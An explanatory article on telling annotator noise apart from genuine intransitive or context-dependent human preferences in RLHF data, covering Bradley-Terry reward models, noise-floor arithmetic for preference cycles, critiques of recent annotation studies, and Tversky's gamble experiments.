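# Telling annotator noise apart from intransitive or context-dependent human preferences

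## What does a preference label record, and why can labels conflict?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people, called annotators, two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The record of each choice is a preference label. The developers then train a language model towards the kind of answer that annotators choose.

Annotators contradict one another and themselves. Sometimes they make mistakes, which a developer can average out. But contradictions can also reflect what people want. Someone may prefer brief answers when in a hurry and long ones when they have time, and two people may have different preferences. Averaging these labels removes part of what the developer set out to measure. Psychologists, economists and statisticians faced the same problem long before language models existed, when they studied choices between gambles and answers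 to opinion surveys, and RLHF researchers now borrow their methods.

### From a choice to a score

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a typical labelling task. Participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, they saw two responses side by side and chose one of five verdicts, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". They could also note their reasons.

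Much of that detail is lost before training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how ratings on even a finely graded scale often end up as a plain win or loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write the resulting record as a prompt, two answers and a label of 0 or 1. This record omits the annotator's hesitation and the questions that came just before. It also often lacks a reliable identifier for the annotator, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Without one, nobody can tell one person who changed their mind from two people who disagree.

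A label also records only which answer the annotator preferred, not how good either answer was. Lambert notes that both answers in a pair can be wrong. The label also depends on the circumstances of the judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity among the influences, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a label "a situated record of comparative judgment".

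Annotators can compare only so many pairs. To judge new answers, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number, its score. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend on nothing but the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

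In other words, the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing) equal the difference in scores. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives A a 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, chance of winning, so about 73 of 100 labels should go to A and 27 to B. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because the difference is still 1. Equal scores give 50 labels each, and a lead of 2 points gives A about 88.

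Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for one favoring B, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula.

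*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has a fixed score. Whenever a person compares two answers, chance adds an independent random amount to each score, and the person picks the answer with the higher total. If the random amounts have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. On this account, all 27 labels for B arose because the random amounts happened to favour B. The same random term covers wrong clicks, changes of mind and differences in taste between annotators.

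One can use the formula without believing this story. Liu and colleagues read the preference probability as the share of a population that would choose A. On that reading, each label is a draw from the population, and the 27 may be people who know exactly what they want. The formula can predict well on either reading (Lambert considers it a useful approximation), so good predictions do not show whether the minority labels are noise or sincere preferences. Strictly, noise, or error, is a random departure of a label from the preference that the annotator holds under the conditions of the question, so someone who sincerely prefers B adds no noise by choosing it.

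### Transitivity and cycles

If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Preferences are transitive if they follow the same rule, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Choices such as A over B, B over C and C over A form a cycle.

People do not choose the same way every time, so transitivity also has to be defined in terms of frequencies. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if, whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time. In a majority cycle, each option beats the next in more than half of the choices. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that no set of scores can produce such a cycle. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next in two-thirds of the choices, and every pair has the same number of labels. The best-fitting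 scores are then all equal, so they predict 50% for every pair and give no sign of the cycle.

The formula can also fail without a majority cycle. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The scores in each pair then differ by one point, so the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If A wins only 60%, the ranking is still A, B, C, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. The part of the log-odds that the scores cannot reproduce is called the cyclic component, although it can exist without a majority cycle. A majority cycle always implies a poor fit, but this example shows that the converse is false. A majority cycle in the pooled choices of many people also doesn't show that any one of them has cyclic preferences.

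### One circle of labels, five explanations

For example, a patient might ask a chatbot about headaches that have come every afternoon for two weeks. A short answer lists only the warning signs that call for a doctor. A thorough answer covers causes, remedies and warning signs in a page. A warm answer is just as long, but much of it addresses the patient's worry, so it contains less medical information. The dataset holds three labels: the short answer beat the thorough one, the thorough one beat the warm one, and the warm one beat the short one.

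The most mundane explanation for a circle is a slip. The annotator ranks the answers short, thorough, warm, but clicked the wrong side on the last pair. The ranking could equally be thorough, warm, short, with the first label wrong, or warm, short, thorough, with the second label wrong. Each correction makes a different answer the best one. A single slip produces a circle only if it falls on the comparison between the annotator's top and bottom answers. If it falls on two neighbours, the labels form a consistent but wrong ranking, so consistent labels don't prove that the annotator was careful. Circles also don't require unusual carelessness. With Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, about one in eight sets of three labels is circular.

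The annotator may have had no settled view to depart from. Theorists usually assume that a person can rank any two options or call them equal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in everyday life people often have no such complete preferences and do not need them. An annotator who has never considered how a chatbot should talk about headaches still has to choose a response. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call such answers non-attitudes, a term from survey research. If an annotator compares three responses in pairs and decides each pair by coin toss, the choices form a circle one time in four. Liu and colleagues also use a coin toss to model careless annotators, who may have firm views but fail to consult them. One set of labels is not enough to tell a careless annotator from one without a view.

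The annotator's criterion may have changed between questions. Suppose the annotator had just read several rambling answers before the first pair, and so valued brevity. A reminder to check medical content then changed the criterion before the second pair, and a message from a frightened patient changed it again before the third. Each label sincerely reflects a sensible ranking, but the rankings differ. The annotator never held a circular preference, and using any one of the three criteria for all three pairs would have produced no cycle.

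The pair being compared can also determine which criterion the annotator uses. The short and thorough answers differ most in length, and this annotator prefers the short one. The thorough and warm answers are equally long, so the annotator chooses the thorough one for its medical content. Next to the warm answer, the short one seems curt, so the annotator chooses the warm one for its tone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise describes cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. This annotator would produce the same cycle tomorrow, even when well rested and given the questions in another order. The labels contain no error, and none of the three answers is best overall.

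All of this assumes one annotator. The labels may instead come from three people, none of whom has a circular preference:

| Person | Ranking, best first | Short or thorough | Thorough or warm | Warm or short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | short, thorough, warm | short | thorough | short |
| Second | thorough, warm, short | thorough | thorough | warm |
| Third | warm, short, thorough | short | warm | warm |

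Every column has a two-to-one majority, and the majorities form a cycle. Zeng and colleagues use an example like this to show that people with transitive preferences can produce intransitive data. If each person labels only one pair, the dataset can contain exactly the three labels from the headache case. One person whose ranking changes over time can produce the same pattern. The term "mixture of orders" covers both situations.

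### What counts as a genuine pattern

From here on, a pattern is genuine if it returns more often than chance would predict when the same person answers the same question under the same conditions. It need not return every time, because even careful people sometimes reverse a close call. The stable circle passes this test, while the slip and the coin toss fail it. Each ranking in the table may also pass, although no single person holds the circle that the rankings form when combined.

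A context-dependent preference can also be genuine. If an annotator favours brevity after every run of rambling answers, and warmth after every frightened message, those conditions are part of the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to survive equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit with related attitudes. That standard is reasonable for values that a model should serve everywhere. It would be too strict as a definition, because it would dismiss some context-dependent preferences before anyone had checked whether they recur under the same conditions.

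An annotator can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will be perfectly consistent as long as the answers stay in the same positions. An annotator may also read "helpful" as "informative" every time, an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, and so consistently answer a question the developer did not mean to ask. Another may reliably reward false answers for sounding confident.

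### Why the cause matters

Collecting more labels is the natural way to correct slips. If an annotator errs independently on one label in five, the majority of three repeats is wrong only about one time in ten. When an annotator has no preference, repetition does little except give a more exact estimate of how often they pick each response. Allowing "about the same" as an answer helps more, and a developer can also give labels made without a preference less weight or drop them.

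A shifting criterion also calls for a better question, such as one that states whether the patient is pressed for time or frightened. Averaging is a poor substitute because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue, it weakens the effect of an annotator's changing state only if the changes are independent and centred on a stable preference. If strain at work pushes judgments the same way for months, the bias remains in the average however many labels the developer collects.

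The developer needs a different model to represent a stable circle of preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes reward models that can do this because they take two answers at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

How to handle disagreement between annotators depends on what their labels are for, which is the central question of Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Annotators may apply the developers' standards to cases that the developers have no time to judge, in which case disagreement is error and the developers may overrule it. Annotators may instead represent the public, and then their disagreement is a finding that the developers need some way to represent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can also come from ambiguity, interpretation or a plurality of values, and that pooling the labels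 in those cases determines which interpretations the model learns from.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label with no information about values needs different treatment from a label that is informative under one framing of the question. This is their reply to the objection that a richer noise model, with separate error rates for annotators and questions, would account for all these cases. They grant that such models exist, but their reply seems right when it comes to choosing a remedy. Two causes can produce the same error rate, and a developer cannot tell from the rate alone whether to ask again, rewrite the question or accept that people differ.

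## How often do people reverse a judgment when asked again?

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask the same person the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. Test-retest agreement is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer. Dataset builders rarely measure it. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that the human annotations in existing benchmarks include no such data.

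In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), ten of the participants who had judged answers to their own ChatGPT questions judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of the repeats, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

| First preference | Same answer favoured again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
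| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% | 41–74% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 57–77% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts on the assumption that every repeat is independent. That assumption is generous, because ten people supplied all 75 repeats and one or two careless annotators could shift the total. Strong preferences look more stable than slight ones, as expected, but a gap of 15 points could arise by chance in a sample this small. The research team nevertheless tested its reward model only on "much better" labels.

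Two features of the design also affect the 68%. A change from a preference to "about the same" counted as a miss, so some of the 24 misses may not be reversals (the paper gives no count of ties). The pairs were also not typical, because the team chose the 15 out of 100 candidates per person in which the user's stored memories made the most substantial difference to the answer.

### How many cycles does noise alone produce?

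Test-retest agreement is useful here because, with a few assumptions, it predicts how many cycles should appear among people whose preferences are perfectly transitive.

Suppose an annotator has a stable preference on every pair, and each time picks the wrong answer with probability e, independently of earlier choices. Two labels for the same pair match if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or both are wrong, which has probability e². The test-retest agreement r is the sum:

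r = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

With r = 0.68, e(1 − e) is 0.16, so e is 0.20. (The other solution, 0.80, would mean that people usually choose the answer they like less.) The error rate is lower than the 32% of repeats that disagree because an error in either label can cause a disagreement.

By the same arithmetic, the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves implies an error rate of about 15%, so a reward model that always predicted the annotator's real preference would match about 85% of the labels. The memory team's model matched 72.8% of the "much better" labels, about 12 points below that 85% ceiling. The team describes this result as approaching the 73.9% self-agreement rate.

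Now take three answers that the annotator really ranks A, B, C. The labels can form a circle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C, C over A. This takes one error, on the pair A and C, and has probability (1 − e)²e, or 12.8%.
- B over A, C over B, A over C. This takes two errors, one on each neighbouring pair, and has probability e²(1 − e), or 3.2%.

Together they equal e(1 − e), or (1 − r)/2, which is 16%. About one triple in six would therefore be circular even if nobody held a circular preference. This is the noise floor, and only cycles above this rate need another explanation. Given the uncertainty in r, the floor could be from 11% to 22%. The memory study couldn't test this prediction because each question had only two answers.

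Finding more preference cycles in one direction than the other doesn't prove intransitivity, because noise doesn't split cycles evenly when most annotators share a ranking. For example, a researcher might sort answers into short, thorough and warm, and find 128 cycles in one direction and 32 in the other among 1,000 triples. With a shared ranking, noise alone can produce this four-to-one ratio.

These results depend on the assumptions, and the equal error rate is the weakest of them. People probably err less when comparing A with C, the top and bottom of their ranking, than when comparing neighbours. If they err 30% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 6% on A against C, overall agreement is still 68%, but the floor drops to about 11% and the other circle becomes the more common one.

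Annotators who remember a pair and repeat their earlier answer, mistakes included, raise r without being any more accurate. The estimated floor is then too low, and cycles caused by ordinary mistakes look real. A change of mind between sessions has the opposite effect, lowering r even though neither answer was a mistake.

### Hard questions and changes of mind

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), shows how much the error rate depends on the question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis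 covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

Depending on the comparison, people's answers differed from their own most frequent answer 6–20% of the time. That measure is closer to e than to 1 − r, so the equivalent test-retest agreement ranges from about 89% to 68%, and the noise floor from about 6% to 16%. Both floors are slightly too low, because a person's most frequent answer reflects their errors as well as their preference. The memory study's figure is at the noisy end of this range.

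Answers were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were evenly split. Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers to the other comparisons to estimate how close a call each repeated comparison was for that person. They found more reversals when the call was closer, when people deliberated longer and when they used more features, and concluded that the instability is not just random noise. This seems too strong, because the result rules out only a constant error rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, pure chance also reverses close calls more often than easy ones.

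To look for real changes of mind, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. People with unstable answers also had unstable models, but that would happen even if their criteria never changed, because 60 noisy choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights. The models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence because constant noise would not produce that trend, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people also relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues note that this could be fatigue or people working out what they think matters, and that choices alone don't show which.

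Practice can change judgments too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long stretch of annotation work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different people. It was 0.51 for those with relevant expertise and 0.39 for the others. These figures are low, but the annotators had gained experience between the rounds, so some of the reversals may be corrections.

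### People with no view

Annotators may also reverse a judgment because they had no preference in the first place. Ghafouri and colleagues describe Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. This suggested that they had no attitude for the survey to measure. Later survey researchers proposed that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

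In the model above, an annotator with a non-attitude has an e of 0.5, the coin toss that makes one triple in four circular.

The memory study's 68% fits a population with many non-attitudes just as well as it fits a uniform error rate. If annotators had firm views on 36% of the pairs, always followed them, and tossed a coin on the other 64%, they would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. If they also had firm views on either all three pairs in a triple or none, the noise floor would still be 16%, because coin tosses produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Only the lopsidedness would disappear, because coin tosses are equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction.

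Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict that all three answers match 52% of the time. With a fourth answer, the predictions are 41% and 44%, but it would take about two thousand questions to detect that difference reliably. Agreement rates alone are a poor way to find non-attitudes, which is presumably why Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at what people were judging.

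### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people talked with language models and scored each reply on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

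The pairs were selected using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score shifts.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| At least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
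| Mean gap in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

They take this to show that inconsistency is routine for the typical annotator, not limited to a few unreliable people. But these are not retest rates, because the answers being scored often differed. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers as well. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, people gave different scores to different answers, as the task required.

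An appendix gives the PRISM rate as 54.9% instead of 19.9% at the same similarity threshold, using 43,933 pairs instead of 683, with no explanation for the difference. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so most of the larger pool probably consists of different answers to one prompt. The 19.9% also doesn't fit the mean gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs, because the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to be around 60 points apart or more on average.

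The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical and the scores still differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Mean gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
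| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so the reply about Kanye West could seem balanced one day and evasive another. A measurement artifact is a score that seems to come from confusion or careless reading.

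The examples can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases were included for having different scores and there is no count of the identical repeats that people scored the same.

The classes also depend on the researchers' own reading of each case, including what kind of content it was and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. Generic content, such as greetings and thanks, was one of their reasons for classing a case as a non-attitude, so it was almost guaranteed that all 18 generic exchanges would end up in that class. Ghafouri and colleagues nevertheless take this result as a sign that the classes capture something real. They acknowledge that the sorting is interpretive and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

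The slider may explain some of these cases. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* shows a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the slider sits if nobody moves it. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50. Some of the repeated answers may also have appeared at the same time. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants saw two new answers from the same model at each turn after the first. For a prompt like "thank you", the two answers could easily be identical. Someone who sees the same sentence twice on one screen may score one copy and leave the other at 50.

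Finally, a person's scores can change without reversing their choices. Someone who scores every answer 20 points higher today than yesterday will still prefer the same answers. The 15-point gaps therefore can't give a value of e for the noise floor.

### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms each person saw each prompt once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. All 673 observations come from only seven pairs. One researcher judged that in three pairs the two prompts were the same request in different words, and that in the other four pairs one prompt was clearly more harmful.

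On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30. In the most extreme case, one annotator rated two prompts 100 and 0, though both asked how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its limits while defeating its safety systems. On the other four pairs, people rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large gaps on equivalent prompts as constructed preferences and the gaps in the wrong direction as non-attitudes.

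These figures are more informative than the overall 35.7%, which counts every large gap, even those in the expected direction. By the definitions in the appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the person rated the worse prompt clearly higher, as the researcher expected.

Even the 16.7% doesn't by itself measure sensitivity to wording. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell how many of those people would have moved 30 points anyway. The prompts may also not be equivalent. For their dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each seed prompt, from harmless to plainly harmful, and kept at most two per seed, so two similar prompts may differ in harm by design. On average, annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, which suggests that many of them saw a real difference. The two prompts about Goldman Sachs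 executives had equal averages, and only 5% of people gave them very different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs, but the survey adds little. They found a significant shift on only one pair, and the reported average shift of 17.7 points is hard to reconcile with their statement that only about 13% of participants moved by 15 points or more on either pair.

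### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency biases annotators' verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. To calculate each annotator's inconsistency ratio, they measured how much the person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores are as scattered within a theme as they are in general. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the other half.

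This ratio measures spread across different prompts, not repeated judgments, and the prompts within a theme differ in harm on purpose. Suppose two people rank five prompts about child safety in the same order, but one scores them 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 and the other scores them 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100. If their other scores are similar, the second person gets a much lower ratio and a higher average without being any more reliable.

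Dividing by each person's general spread corrects for people who rate every prompt near 100, since both of their spreads are small, but not for people who reach the top of the scale only in the gravest themes. High scores may therefore cause the apparent consistency rather than result from it. Having people rate the same prompts again would show which is true.

The abstract also overstates the effect of filtering. It reports that removing inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves' mean ratings. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by about half as much.

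The claim that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two rates, although no developer would apply both filters at once. The flips are also not separate evidence of bias, because if one half of the annotators scores everything higher, some borderline prompts will score above 50 whatever the reason for the higher scores.

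Ghafouri and colleagues address two rival explanations, the first being that people were not paying attention. They answer that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with wording and type of content. That makes it unlikely that a few people clicking at random explain all the inconsistencies. But someone can pass a check and stop paying attention ten minutes later, and the link with content comes largely from the researchers' own classification. The cases they call measurement artifacts are ones in which they think somebody didn't read the answer.

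They also argue that a standard noise model handles errors that lean towards leniency poorly. This reply is weaker than their point that different causes need different remedies, because if some annotators are more lenient than others, a statistical model can give each person their own baseline and remove most of the difference. But the model could not distinguish a lenient score of 40 that came from a considered view from one that came from no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on, and leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

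## When does a cycle in one person's choices show an intransitive preference?

When an annotator judges each pair only once, a single mistake can create a cycle. Mistakes matter much less when the same person judges every pair many times, and psychologists have long run such experiments with gambles. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which reports the best known of these experiments, found people whose majority choices formed a cycle even after 20 repetitions of each pair. Researchers still disagree about whether those people had intransitive preferences, and their arguments apply equally to an annotator comparing chatbot answers.

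### Tversky's gambles

Each gamble gave some chance of winning a prize and otherwise paid nothing. From one gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24, or about four percentage points.

| Prize | Chance of winning | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 7/24 (29%) | $1.46 |
| $4.75 | 8/24 (33%) | $1.58 |
| $4.50 | 9/24 (38%) | $1.69 |
| $4.25 | 10/24 (42%) | $1.77 |
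| $4.00 | 11/24 (46%) | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number, but they saw the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. This made small differences in chance hard to judge, and nobody could work out the average payouts exactly.

Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could reliably produce intransitive choices, not how common they are, so he selected people who seemed likely to make them. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates first judged the four pairs of neighbouring gambles and the pair made up of the two end gambles, three times each. Eight of them usually chose the bigger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but the better chance of winning in the end pair, and only these eight continued. Over five weekly sessions they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. After each session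 they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

Six of the eight produced majority cycles. Participant 3 is a good example:

| Steps apart | Pairs | How often participant 3 took the bigger prize |
|---|---|---|
| One | $5.00 or $4.75; $4.75 or $4.50; $4.50 or $4.25; $4.25 or $4.00 | 75%, 80%, 95%, 100% |
| Two | $5.00 or $4.50; $4.75 or $4.25; $4.50 or $4.00 | 70%, 65%, 80% |
| Three | $5.00 or $4.25; $4.75 or $4.00 | 60%, 40% |
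| Four | $5.00 or $4.00 | 25% |

This person chose $5.00 over $4.25 in 60% of choices and $4.25 over $4.00 every time, but chose $4.00 over $5.00 in 75% of choices.

### How small steps lead in a circle

Tversky had predicted this pattern from a simple rule: if the chances of winning differ noticeably, take the better chance, and otherwise take the bigger prize. Suppose someone ignores any difference in chance of up to 2/24:

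- Between $5.00 and $4.75, the chances differ by 1/24. The person ignores this and takes $5.00.
- Between $4.75 and $4.25, they differ by 2/24. The person ignores this too and takes $4.75.
- Between $4.25 and $5.00, they differ by 3/24. Now the person notices, and takes $4.25 for its better chance.

The two differences that the person ignored add up to one that they notice, so their choices form a cycle. Tversky called the rule a lexicographic semiorder. One participant described it almost exactly in an interview afterwards. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the participant answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

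How often the pattern appears depends on the size of the steps between gambles. Tversky gave the selection test to another 36 students, and 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only 6 did when he doubled the steps in chance, and 8 did when he cut the steps in prize to 10 cents.

A person's choices can also form a cycle when the person ignores nothing. Suppose each step in prize is worth 2.5 points, but an advantage in chance is worth the square of the number of steps. For gambles two steps apart, the larger prize is worth 5 points and the better chance 4, so the person chooses the larger prize. For gambles four steps apart, the larger prize is worth 10 points and the better chance 16, so the person chooses the better chance. This person takes the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one, the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one, and the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one.

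Tversky proved that when people compare options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages, across three or more attributes, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. People who instead give each option a total score and compare the totals can't produce a cycle. Annotators who see two chatbot answers side by side can use either method.

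In a second experiment, students compared imaginary college applicants with scores for intellect, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected participants who seemed likely to make circular choices, 15 out of 36, and adjusted the profiles to fit the differences they seemed to ignore. Their choices were circular in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% he expected from the best-fitting transitive model. None of them had noticed that their choices were circular. One said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but after hearing the rule called it a reasonable way to choose.

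### Why Tversky tested majorities

Tversky defined a person as preferring A to B if they choose A over B more than half the time. Under this definition, transitivity becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out majority cycles, where the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time.

This test is useful because ordinary errors can't break the rule in the long run. If a person has a fixed ranking and errs on less than half of the choices for each pair, the option they prefer will eventually win a majority in every pair, so the majorities will follow the ranking. At an error rate of 20%, about one triple in six is circular in a single round, as calculated earlier. After 20 repetitions, the preferred option fails to win a majority in a given pair only about once in 400 cases.

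Close calls are harder because, if the error rate on a pair is 45%, the wrong option still wins a majority of 20 choices about a quarter of the time. Tversky also didn't let participants say they had no preference. If someone chooses by coin toss on every pair, then ignoring ties, either option is equally likely to win the majority, and repeating the questions doesn't make cycles less common.

A majority cycle in 20 repetitions therefore needs a significance test, and Tversky's test found significant violations in five of the eight participants. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had calculated the significance incorrectly. Weak stochastic transitivity restricts only which side of 50% each probability is on. When choices violate it, the best-fitting probabilities that still satisfy it lie exactly at 50%, the edge of what it allows, where the standard chi-square distribution that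 Tversky used does not apply. With the correct distribution, only one violation remained significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

Iverson and Falmagne's test was conservative. Using newer methods, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (*Violations of transitive preference*, 2024) found significant violations in three of the eight participants (1, 3 and 6).

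Tversky also noted that all the violations ran in the direction he had predicted, which would be very unlikely if people had chosen at random. But errors around a shared ranking can also favour one direction, as explained earlier, and he had selected people who chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles.

### Circular majorities from transitive rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues' more basic objection was that even a violation of weak stochastic transitivity that is beyond statistical doubt doesn't imply an intransitive preference.

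In their example, a student meets an adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). The adviser always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. This makes her ranking A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays.

The adviser chooses A over B on Mondays and Fridays, B over C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C over A on Wednesdays and Fridays. If the student offers each pair equally often on each day, each of these choices wins two-thirds of the time. The student sees a majority cycle, although the adviser has a transitive ranking every day and never makes a mistake.

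The arithmetic is the same for three voters who each hold one of the rankings, like the three people who disagreed about headache advice. In both cases the data come from a mixture of rankings. Under Tversky's definition, each of a person's repeated choices counts as a vote, so the definition is open to the same paradox as majority voting.

An annotator whose criterion shifts with the answers they have just read is in the adviser's position.

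### The triangle inequality

Changing rankings can't produce every possible pattern, however. For any one ranking, score 1 if it puts A above B, add 1 if it puts B above C, and subtract 1 if it puts A above C. There are six possible rankings:

| Ranking | A above B | B above C | A above C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
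| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is never 2, because that would take a circle: A above B, B above C and C above A. If a person switches between rankings, the long-run total is an average of zeros and ones, so it can't be more than 1. Writing p(A,B) for the share of choices in which A beats B, this gives the triangle inequality:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

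The inequality has to hold for every way of assigning the three letters to the options. With up to five options, any set of percentages that satisfies all these inequalities could have come from some mixture of rankings. With six or more options, the percentages must also meet further conditions, which are covered by the tests that handle many options.

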